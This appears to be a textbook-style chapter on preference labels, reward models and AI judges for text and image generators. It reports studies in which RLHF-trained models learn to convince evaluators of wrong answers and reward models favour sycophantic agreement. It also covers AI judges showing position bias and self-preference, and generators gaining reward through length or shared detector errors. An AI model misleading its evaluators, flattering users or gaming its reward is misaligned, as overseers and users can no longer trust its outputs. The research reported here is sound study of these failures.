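Pairs of annotators agreed 65% of the time on ImageReward's images and 78% on HPDv2's. For text, InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time. These rates alone don't distinguish mistakes from real differences in preference. If everyone preferred A but each annotator pressed the wrong button 20% of the time, two annotators would agree on 68% of pairs. They would also agree on 68% if nobody made mistakes but 20% of people preferred B, in which case the minority labels would be accurate.

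Researchers can estimate how often annotators are careless by planting questions with an obvious answer. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited native English speakers with perfect approval records on the research platform Prolific. They mixed the genuine answers with some that the same model had written for a different prompt. The annotators rated these lower than the genuine answer beside them more than 97% of the time. Inattention was therefore rare in this group, though an annotator can pass such a check and still answer difficult questions at random.

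Difficulty explains much of the disagreement. In Wu and colleagues' test set, agreement was 93% when the images came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, and 62% when they came from two generators of similar quality. Agreement also depends on what annotators are judging. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Hosking and colleagues measured 0.94 for whether an answer refused the request and 0.64 for whether it contained a factual error. A refusal is easy to see, but finding a false statement may require looking it up. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three annotators compared sets of images. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when everyone agrees), was 0.62 and 0.56 for prompts from two caption collections but 0.41 for a more challenging collection.

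The remaining disagreement includes real differences between people, and measuring those requires data that record who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links the backgrounds and stated preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings of replies from 21 language models. The ranking of the models depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. Part of this variation arises because participants chose their own topics, so they were often rating answers to different questions. Most commercial labelling can't separate taste from error in this way. HPDv2, for instance, doesn't record which annotator made each choice.

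### What random mistakes do to a reward

Suppose that annotators mark the wrong output in a fraction e of cases, regardless of what the outputs are. A true preference p then appears in the labels as

observed share = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

If 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels flip, the observed share preferring A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference falls from ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. A still wins. The majority choice stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels flip, so a developer can recover the right order by collecting more labels. But flipping 20% of labels shrinks every majority's margin over 50% to three-fifths of its true size, so detecting a small preference takes nearly three times as many labels (1/0.6², or 2.8).

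Noise does more damage to the size of the differences between scores. A 99% preference should give a difference of 4.6, but if 20% of labels are flipped, it appears as a 79% preference and gives a difference of 1.35. A slightly bad answer and a disastrous one can therefore get similar scores. Christiano and colleagues allowed for noise by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Ma and colleagues' reward model predicts a range for each score instead of a single value, so it can represent uncertainty about close cases. This raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's test set, but by less than one percentage point on the other three test sets.

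Errors that all favor the same answer don't cancel out. For example, annotators might compare a correct but hesitant answer with a wrong but confident one. Of those who check the facts, 60% choose the correct answer. If a fifth of all annotators don't check and simply choose the confident one, the correct answer's share falls to 0.8 × 60%, or 48%, and it loses. Collecting more labels from the same workforce only makes the developer more confident in the wrong result.

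### Length, confidence and agreement

Annotators favour long answers more than the content justifies. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that much of the rise in reward during RLHF came from longer outputs. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answer even when the answer was no more likely to be right. Lambert adds that an answer's opening words have an outsized influence on which answer annotators choose. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct in training than flattery.

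Hosking and colleagues tested how a confident tone affects annotators' judgments. They instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, hid these instructions from the annotators, and asked separate groups to rate overall quality, look for errors and judge how assertive each answer was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Compared with these checks, the annotators missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer sounded assertive. Across all answers, assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with the quality ratings. The correlation alone doesn't establish causation, because good answers may come across as more confident, but the comparison with the researchers' checks suggests that an assertive tone makes errors harder to notice.

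Factual errors also lower an answer's rating less than they should. In a separate part of the study, one group rated 900 outputs for quality "according to whatever criteria they feel are important" and another marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors, and statements that contradicted the material in the request, lowered it much less. So an error can have little effect on a rating either because the annotator doesn't notice it or because they notice it and give it little weight.

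Human preference labels can also reward sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and found that whether a reply matched the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which reply annotators chose. The study also tested Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 on replies to users who held common misconceptions. The reward model scored a reply that agreed with the user above one that corrected them without explanation 95% of the time. It did better when the correction included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time.

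People also tend to prefer replies that take their side when they ask about their own lives. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants rated replies that took their side higher in quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again, although these replies left them more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. A careful annotator with no stake in the conflict might have preferred different replies.

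Training a model on human preference labels can make the annotators' task harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers from the RLHF-trained models more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. The time limit matters because paid annotators usually work under one too.

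### Do image reward models have a house style?

A preference for polished pictures does little harm until someone asks for something else. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *Position*, a paper against training all image generators towards one standard of beauty. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for features that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Generators made one image from each original caption and one from its rewrite. Each reward model then scored both images against the rewritten prompt, and the researchers counted how often the image that fitted the prompt better scored higher.

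| Model | Better-fitting image scored higher |
|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

HPSv3, the most accurate model at predicting choices on its own test set, did worse than chance at picking the image that better fitted the rewritten prompt. The correct answers came from a large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed well with human ratings (a kappa of 0.80). CLIP did well on the test, so the rewritten prompts were not too difficult to understand. A repeat of the test used 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or odd exposure. On a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15, HPSv3 scored clean generated images 5.9 points higher on average than the photographs, even though the prompt described the photograph's style. It also favoured happy faces. When the prompt asked for an angry face,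 HPSv3 gave the angry face the higher score only 19% of the time.

The labelling process partly explains this. Ma and colleagues accepted only annotators who tended to agree with the artists, and they trained on pairs where nearly everyone made the same choice (the paper gives the threshold as 90% in one place and 95% in another). Guo and colleagues object that unusual tastes show up as disagreement, so filtering for agreement removes them. Most of the annotators were also young, with 89% between 18 and 40.

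*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) traced a preference for attractive faces from annotators to generated images. The researchers told 47 people that they would be ranking AI-generated faces, but half the faces were real photographs. They compared only the photographs to rule out differences in how well a generator had drawn the faces. People still ranked the faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was larger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

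The researchers then edited 100 faces to strengthen or weaken each of 40 features. Attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other feature for PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49), another reward model. For ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30, and three other features correlated more strongly. This may be because its annotators were instructed to judge fidelity and the match with the prompt, not personal taste. Raising a score can also make images contradict the prompt. The researchers asked a generator called PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate model's estimate of the faces' attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

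Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used the same technique to see what else changes when an image's score goes up. Raising the PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Raising the HPS or ImageReward score turned more than 80% of images of Black people into images that a classifier labelled White, although the prompts didn't mention race. So PickScore and ImageReward, which coped fairly well with deliberately ugly prompts, have strong biases of other kinds. Both experiments adjusted the starting noise of individual images rather than training a generator. But Mannering and colleagues also fine-tuned two generators, one with HPSv2.1 and one with PickScore, and the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female.

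Each reward model therefore biases images in a different way. According to *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with bright light, dense detail and vivid colour. Training with it made one image editor's results unnaturally bright and intricate but improved another's, which had been plain.

### What the remedies have achieved

The easiest remedy is to ask about image quality instead of aesthetic preference. Mannering and colleagues found that this weakened the bias toward attractive faces but did not remove it. They also tried adjusting the scores afterwards by an amount that depended on how attractive the face was. They fitted this correction on 1,000 images and tested it on 9,000 more from the same generator. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, it cut the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09. A developer can make this kind of correction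 only for a bias that someone has already found and can measure. Averaging several reward models doesn't require knowing the biases in advance, and *Follow-Your-Preference* reports that it produced more balanced images. Averaging can cancel biases that differ between models, but it can't remove a bias that all of them share.

Detailed feedback does not always produce a better reward model than a single overall rating. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using about 5,000 images, each rated by nine people for how well it would serve a purpose, such as a phone background. One reward model learned from the average rating alone. Others first predicted up to 12 separate qualities, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the right objects, and combined them into an overall score. The simple model predicted people's ratings better, and its labels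 would also cost less if each extra quality cost as much to label as the overall rating. However, the detailed labels came from an AI model, not from people. Detailed feedback did help in a second, artificial test, where the researchers knew which qualities determined the preference. Its value therefore seems to depend on asking about the right qualities, which developers seldom know beforehand.

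Expert annotators agree with one another more often than other annotators do. On ImageReward's pairs, researchers agreed 71% of the time and hired annotators 65%. Experts can recognise factual errors that crowdworkers would miss, but in matters of taste, higher agreement may only mean that the developer has selected similar people. Ma and colleagues report that average agreement rose from 59.9% in HPDv2 to 76.5% in HPDv3 and take this as a sign of better data, but they had also changed the images and screened the annotators against artists' choices. Researchers also use the word "expert" loosely. Wu and colleagues list their own annotators as experts in a comparison of datasets, but describe them in the text as "average annotators" with no training in art.

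None of this helps when people want different things. Suppose 60% of users consistently prefer vivid colours and 40% consistently prefer muted ones. A single reward model scores vivid images higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which matches no user's preference. If the drift penalty's β is 0.1, the best generator for that reward raises the odds of a vivid image nearly 60-fold. If the starting model made both kinds equally often, the trained one would make vivid images about 98% of the time, and the 40% who prefer muted colours would almost never get them.

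A developer can instead fit a reward to each group or person. Guo and colleagues tested Flux Krea, a generator tuned to its makers' own taste instead of a general standard. It followed the prompts for deliberately ugly images better than the other open versions of the same generator. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users, then tests it on 50 of that user's choices that were not used for fitting. These users had made the most comparisons, whereas a new user of an app has made none. Personal rewards would also not correct errors that people share. A reward fitted to someone who trusts confident answers will favour confident answers, and one fitted to someone who likes to be told they are right may encourage more sycophancy than a reward based on strangers' choices.

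## Can an AI model judge in people's place?

AI models now make many of the choices that developers once paid annotators to make. On requests with no single right answer, leading models from late 2025 pick the same reply as a person about 70% of the time, and two annotators typically agree 65% to 80% of the time. In an early comparison, people liked a generator trained on AI labels as much as one trained on human labels. But AI judges often make the same errors as one another, so adding a second judge exposes few of the first one's errors. Developers still need some human labels to find and correct these errors.

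### Choosing under written principles

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful replies without any human labels of harm. The method uses a "constitution", a short list of written principles. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each prompt, and an AI model picks the one that better fits a principle. The developers train a reward model on these picks, then use it for reinforcement learning as they would with human labels.

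Anthropic still used human choices to train the reward model on helpfulness. Replacing the human labels for harm meant that developers could change the principles without collecting new labels, and outsiders could read the principles. Anthropic also wanted the assistant to explain its objections instead of giving evasive replies. But under a principle such as "choose the less harmful reply", what counts as harm depends on the judging model.

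### Standing in for an annotator

An AI judge can also do the annotator's job directly, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 compare summaries and chatbot replies. They gave the judge instructions, a text and two candidate summaries, and it first wrote out its reasons. They then included those reasons in a second prompt and asked it which summary was better, "1" or "2".

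Lee and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave to "1" and "2", the numbers standing for the two summaries. If it gave 60% to "1" and 20% to "2", with the rest on other tokens, the label would be 0.75 for the first summary and 0.25 for the second. They then reversed the order of the summaries, asked again and averaged the two results. A reward model trained on such labels can learn that some pairs are nearly tied. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

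In a second version, direct RLAIF, the judge itself rates every new output from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, then rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so an average of 7.3 becomes 0.4. This avoids a reward model that goes out of date as the generator changes, but the judge has to run throughout training.

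### Scoring its own outputs

In self-rewarding language models, the same model writes several answers to a prompt and scores each one using a judging prompt. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, DPO trains the model on many such pairs, and the cycle repeats with the newly trained model. This is meant to improve the model's judging along with its writing. But if the model can't recognise a fault in its own answers, it may reward the fault and train on it in the next round.

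Lee and colleagues tested a single round of something similar, using direct RLAIF for helpful dialogue with a judge identical to the generator before training. People preferred the trained model's replies to the original's 66% of the time. A model can therefore learn from its own judgments, probably because recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. Because the test covered only one round, it doesn't show how long the gains would continue.

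### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, often written for one particular prompt. A judge checks an output against each criterion, and a formula combines the results into a reward. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without verifiable answers, as Lambert notes. Take the earlier example of a person who asks whether to accept a job and pastes in the contract. A developer might write this rubric:

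| Criterion | Weight | A: congratulations | B: questions | C: repayment clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out a hidden cost in the contract | 5 | No | No | Yes |
| Gives a view on whether to accept | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Considers the person's hopes and worries | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Contains no false statements | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Reply C meets criteria worth 5 + 1 of the 10 points, so its reward is 0.6. The average for the three replies is 0.4, so training with GRPO would make C more probable and the other two less probable. In this example's invented figures, only 20% of readers chose C at once, so the rubric's result differs from a count of first choices. A rubric is a practical way to apply the kind of stated standard that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want in place of preferences.

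An AI judge can be more accurate on some criteria than on others. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a generator to comment on stories. The reward was the average of three scores between 0 and 1, for addressing the story's biggest problem, being specific to the story, and suggesting changes that would improve it. Each score came from a small model trained on human ratings. The scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.87 for specificity, but only 0.54 for addressing the biggest problem. A generator can gain reward on the poorly measured criterion without improving much. In a separate evaluation of overall quality, the trained scorers correlated with people at 0.43, slightly better than a panel of language models at 0.38.

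### Judging images

Vision-language models can judge images in the same ways. To check whether an image matches its prompt, a developer can split the prompt into yes-or-no questions and score each one by the probability the model gives to "yes". For "a cat with two horns", the questions might be "Is there a cat?" and "Does it have two horns?" The model can also look for defects, such as blur or extra fingers, and rate how attractive the image is.

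Suppose an attractive picture shows a cat with elf ears instead of horns, and a blurry one shows the horns. The judge gives the attractive picture 0.98 and 0.02 on the two questions about the prompt, which average 0.5, along with 0.9 for lack of defects and 0.8 for appeal. The blurry picture gets 0.9 for matching the prompt, 0.3 for lack of defects and 0.4 for appeal. With equal weights, the attractive picture wins by 0.73 to 0.53. If matching the prompt counts three times as much as each of the other two scores, the blurry picture wins by 0.68 to 0.64.

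A vision-language model can agree closely with people on whether an image fits its prompt, as one did in Guo and colleagues' test. Predicting which image people will like takes more training on human choices, like HPSv3's.

Without that training, a general vision-language model judges images differently from people. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL with those of Pick-a-Pic users. The model tended to favour images with a coherent subject and consistent style. It gave too little weight to photorealism, even when the prompt included terms for it such as "8k" or "hyper-detailed". People cared more about a realistic look and were more willing to overlook a missing style detail.

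*TASTE* (2026) uses an AI model to help recognise what is in a picture, but relies on designers for the standard by which to judge it. Its image scorer for graphic design represents each picture with a vision-language model that stays unchanged during training. Small networks on top learn a separate score for each design criterion from designers' choices, and another flags hallucinated content.

### How often judges pick what people pick

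*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared three AI judges with people on 27,734 pairs of replies. The comparison left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, so it mostly covered advice, opinions and creative writing.

| Judge | Same choice as the person | Same choice as another judge, on average | Chose the second reply |
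|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 70.0% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 68.0% | 81.8% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Google) | 70.5% | 82.6% | 52.1% |

The researchers randomised the order of the replies, and people chose the second one almost exactly half the time. All three AI judges chose it more often, a fault called position bias. If a judge decides some pairs by order and the rest by content, the second reply should win half of the pairs decided by content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second reply 61.2% of the time, so it must have decided at least 22% of the pairs by order (61.2 − 38.8). For GPT-5.1 the minimum is 6%.

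The judges also differed from people over content. After an adjustment for length, all three favoured replies about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people favoured flexibility and accepting uncertainty. Fulfilling a harmful or inappropriate request helped a reply about six percentage points less with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. A developer might welcome that difference, and agreement with people would then be the wrong way to test a judge.

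Agreement is lower in some specialised tasks. In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters compared 500 pairs of story continuations. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched their choices 60% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 62%. A judge the researchers trained from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 68%, while an ordinary reward model built on the same Qwen model reached 54%.

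The trained judge writes an analysis before it chooses. To teach it this, Li and colleagues took more than 4,000 pairs of stories that screenwriters had already judged and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between them and explain why. They kept the roughly 1,400 explanations where Gemini agreed with the screenwriters whichever story came first. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the judge for correct choices on the remaining pairs and on other pairs where several AI models agreed.

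Training a story generator with the better judge also produced better stories. The judge compared one reference story from each group with each of the other stories, which earned +1 for beating it or −1 for losing. People preferred the resulting stories to those from a generator trained with the ordinary reward model 63% of the time.

### Judges and the votes of real users

People in these studies usually knew they were giving a judgment for research, whereas readers who vote on a website are there for their own reasons. Wedgwood and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's choices with votes on two Reddit forums, one for legal advice and one for academics, and found that they agreed only about 30% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time, so GPT-5.1 usually picked the less popular reply. Users of the legal forum liked replies that pointed to outside resources, which GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured.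 On the academic forum, GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal comments to the short, informal ones that users liked.

A larger comparison found almost no relationship between AI rankings and users' votes. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. To allow for differences in traffic, they ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question. On a test sample, the average correlation between the AI judge's and users' rankings was −0.13 for ChatGPT, −0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.00 for Llama and 0.18 for Claude. A simple predictor that used scores for each answer's logic, emotion and expression reached 0.36, so the text contained some information about popularity.

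The researchers also asked language models to write answers aimed at four levels of popularity. For the higher levels, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Real answers tended to get more votes when they had emotional appeal and memorable expression, and slightly fewer when they used explicit logic. A predictor trained on the AI-written answers failed on the real ones, with a correlation of −0.07.

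However, votes are an imperfect standard. Ranking answers within a question doesn't remove the advantage of posting early, and Zhang and colleagues treat votes as a measure of engagement, not preference. They also asked 100 people to compare AI answers with real ones and choose which they would rather like or endorse. People chose the AI answer 60% of the time, although they thought the real answer was more human in 93% of comparisons. The low correlations may therefore partly reflect a difference between voting on a website and choosing between two answers side by side.

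### What agreement between judges tells us

Agreement between judges is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. If two judges each match a person on 70% of pairs, and their disagreements with the person are independent, they should agree with each other on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of pairs. Wedgwood and colleagues found that judges agreed on about 82%, which suggests that they share many of their mistakes.

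The two judges each match the person on 70% of pairs and agree with each other on 82%, so both must match the person on 61%, both must differ from the person on 21%, and they must split on the other 18%. When one judge differs from the person, the other also does 70% of the time (21/30). When the judges agree on a reply, the person chose it 74% of the time (61/82), which is only slightly better than the 70% for a single judge. If the judges were independent, that figure would be 84% (49/58).

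Some of the overlap in the judges' disagreements with people may be harmless. If a person is careless or has unusual tastes, two judges that follow the majority view would both disagree with that person. But random human mistakes would not explain why all three judges leaned towards concreteness and measurable processes when people leaned the other way.

Shared errors can also make a bad measurement look valid. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and AI judges rated the same samples of model behaviour. The judges' ratings tended to match how the models described themselves in a questionnaire, but the people's ratings did not. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges might have concluded that it worked. Length, formatting and enthusiasm didn't account for the match in this study, though length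 strongly influenced ratings of wordiness, with a correlation of 0.87 for the judges and 0.44 for people.

### How large is self-preference?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs or those of related models. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 chose replies from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI reply and people didn't, the replies differed in how they handled a harmful request. Part of the gap may therefore come from GPT-5.1 and people judging refusals differently.

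Judges differ widely in how they score their own outputs relative to those of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares these scores for ten judges. Kimi K2.6 scored its own outputs higher by an average of 1.09 points, GPT-5.5 by 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.51. Grok 4.3 scored its own lower by 0.67 points, and a small Qwen model by 0.90. These are raw differences, and the apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

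A strong model used as a judge may score its own outputs higher because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews ways to allow for this, such as using tasks with verifiable answers to check whether a judge favours its own answer even when it is wrong. Other studies in the review link self-preference to how predictable the text is to the judge, which would favour writing that resembles the judge's own.

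Comparing a judge's marks with an expert's raises a similar problem. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o1 write feedback on 90 answers by programming students. Three researchers and the model then scored the feedback on five criteria, such as whether it identified a flaw without giving away the solution. The model gave its own feedback higher marks than the researchers did. A gap like this indicates self-preference only if the judge is less generous to feedback from others.

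Self-preference doesn't always distort training. If a generator's outputs are compared only with one another, an equal bonus for all of them cancels out. But if the judge gives a larger bonus to outputs that sound more like its own writing, training will push the generator towards that style.

### Does training on AI labels work as well?

In early tests, AI labels worked about as well as human labels. Lee and colleagues trained one version of a small PaLM 2 model on AI labels and another on human labels. People preferred the AI-trained version's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, and the human-trained version's 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In direct comparisons, people preferred the AI-trained version to the human-trained one 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue, which is statistically a tie.

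People rated 88% of the AI-trained version's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained version and 64% for the starting model. However, they rated only harmlessness, so an unhelpful refusal could score well. Adding AI labels to human ones brought no improvement over human labels alone.

A newer comparison, *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), gave mixed results. It tested labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. The researchers trained some generators on these labels and others on 50,000 original labels from an Anthropic dataset, and four annotators compared the outputs. The probe's labels gave better results with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model. The original labels gave better results with DPO, which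 was more sensitive to labelling errors, though the probe's labels still did clearly better than random ones. Each result comes from 250 comparisons, so the margin of error is about six percentage points. The experiment also tested a probe rather than a leading AI model writing out its reasons.

### Swapping, panels and updated prompts

A simple remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. If a judge gives reply A a 55% chance of being better when it comes first and 75% when it comes second, the average is 65%. Lee and colleagues averaged the two results this way, while Li and colleagues discarded pairs where the judge's choice changed with the order. Both approaches double the number of judgments, and neither affects a preference for long answers or a familiar style.

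A panel of judges has the same limit as an average of several reward models. It can reduce errors specific to one model, including self-preference if the judges come from different companies, but not errors that all the judges share. If pairs of judges disagree 18% of the time, as they did in Wedgwood and colleagues' tests, a panel of three is unanimous about 73% of the time, and its verdict is then the same as any one judge's.

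An AI judge that agrees well with people today may do worse later, even if the model stays the same. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls this judge drift and attributes it to changes in the cases the judge evaluates. The researchers tested judges on conversations between shoppers and a chatbot, using human scores to rewrite the judges' prompts at intervals. The updates could restore accuracy after a shift, but no method or schedule always worked best. The judges received a human score after every reply, and a company would rarely have such complete feedback.

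### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

A small human sample can correct a bias that no panel would reveal. Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer reply in 70% of them. People then label a random 500 of the same pairs. In this sample the judge picks the longer reply 71% of the time and people pick it 57% of the time, so the judge's bias is 14 percentage points. The estimate for all 10,000 pairs is

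corrected share = AI share on all pairs − (AI share − human share, both on the sample)

or 70% − (71% − 57%) = 56%. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to the DPO loss:

corrected loss = average loss with AI labels − average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label) on the human sample

For example, the generator might imply an 80% chance that the longer reply wins. If the judge chose the longer reply and the person chose the shorter one, the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, with the judge's label and −ln 0.2, or 1.61, with the person's. Subtracting the difference (0.22 − 1.61) adds 1.39 to the loss for that pair before averaging, which pushes the generator towards the person's choice. When the human-labelled pairs come from a different generator, the method also gives more weight to those that resemble the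 AI-labelled pairs.

Xia and colleagues tested the correction with AI judges that they had deliberately biased. In the summarising test, the judge favoured long summaries and matched the trusted labels 63% of the time. With trusted labels for 20% of the data, summaries from ordinary DPO beat the reference summaries 71.8% of the time. The correction raised this to 74.6%, a little over a quarter of the way to the 81.6% achieved with trusted labels throughout. It closed about a third of the corresponding gap in dialogue, and more than half in a test of writing positive film reviews.

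However, the trusted labels came from AI models used in place of people. For summaries and dialogue, that model was Claude Haiku 5.5, which also judged the results above. The experiments show that the correction moves a generator towards a chosen standard, but they don't measure how much people would notice the change.

Pham and colleagues adapted the method to image generators. For a pair with a human label, the training target becomes

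AI label + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

If people have labelled a quarter of the pairs, the multiplier is 4. When the judge gives image A a 0.7 chance of winning and a person chooses image B, the target for A is 0.7 + 4 × (0 − 0.7), or −2.1. The target can fall below zero, unlike a probability, because it also makes up for the three-quarters of pairs where no person has corrected the judge. Pham and colleagues report that the method came close to the results of full human labelling with a quarter of the human labels.

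The pairs that people label have to represent the rest of the data. If they are all easy, the correction will miss the judge's errors on hard pairs. Developers should also correct the judge using labels it wasn't trained on, because its errors on its training labels will look smaller than its errors elsewhere.

The correction removes the average bias, but inaccurate AI labels add little information. In the simple case of estimating a share near 50%, 500 human labels plus unlimited AI labels that match people 70% of the time are at best as informative as about 600 human labels. With 90% agreement, the limit is about 1,400. AI labels may help more in training, where they also expose the generator to a wider range of prompts.

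### Where the judge's standards come from

An AI judge's standards come mostly from people, though indirectly. The text used in the first stage of training contains many reviews, arguments and corrections. Developers then usually tune the model on human examples and preference labels, so some AI labels reflect the tastes of earlier annotators, including any preference for long or confident answers. PaLM 2 had not been through reinforcement learning when Lee and colleagues used it as a judge, so its standards came from its training text, examples of following instructions, and the prompt. Giving it detailed rating instructions, like those for human annotators, improved its agreement with people on only some of the tasks.

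An AI judge can also inherit standards from the people and models that label its training data. Li and colleagues trained their story judge partly on screenwriters' labels and partly on pairs on which several AI models agreed. Requiring agreement removes many careless errors but keeps any preference the models share. The screenwriters' labels reflect the taste of one profession, which may differ from that of ordinary readers.

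Principles and rubrics make part of the standard visible. For example, anyone can read that a hidden cost in a contract counts for five points and propose a different number. But the judge still has to interpret each criterion, and someone has to choose the weights, which decided the winning picture in the example of the horned cat.

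## Can a reward be had without comparing outputs?

A program can reward a correct answer or a picture with the right number of cats, and a few hundred good images can be enough to tune an image generator. Neither method requires comparing outputs. But a program can check only what someone has defined exactly, and a correct picture can still be unattractive. Methods that learn from examples often still depend on human comparisons, because they choose the examples using a reward model trained on such comparisons.

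### Checking answers to questions

For a math problem, a program extracts the final answer from the generator's output and compares it with the known answer. For a programming task, it runs the code against a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. GRPO compares the generator's solutions to the same problem with one another, so the generator learns nothing from a problem if all the solutions are wrong.

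Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) call such rewards sparse in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. The reward comes only at the end, so it doesn't show which step went wrong, and a lucky guess after faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound argument. Some developers train a second model to score each step, but that model can also make mistakes. Checkable rewards are also specific to their tasks, and no test can settle whether someone should take a job in another city or which of two poems is better.

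### Counting objects and reading signs

Image generators can earn rewards for objects and lettering. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two main formulas:

counting reward = 1 − |objects drawn − objects requested| / objects requested

lettering reward = 1 − letters to correct / letters requested, with a minimum of 0

If the prompt asks for four cats and the picture has three, the reward is 0.75. A sign that reads "COFEE" instead of "COFFEE" is missing one of six letters, so the reward is 0.83. For colours and positions, part of the reward is for the right number of objects and the rest is for the right colour or position. Partial credit lets the generator learn even when every image in a group is wrong. *SpatialReward* (2026) extends checkable rewards to finer spatial relations.

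Training raised accuracy from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test of objects, counts, colours and positions, and from 59% to 92% on rendering text in images. Automatic measures of image quality hardly changed. The GenEval reward used the same object detector as the test, and the training prompts came from the same templates as the test prompts. If the detector miscounts, the same error can raise both the generator's reward and its test score.

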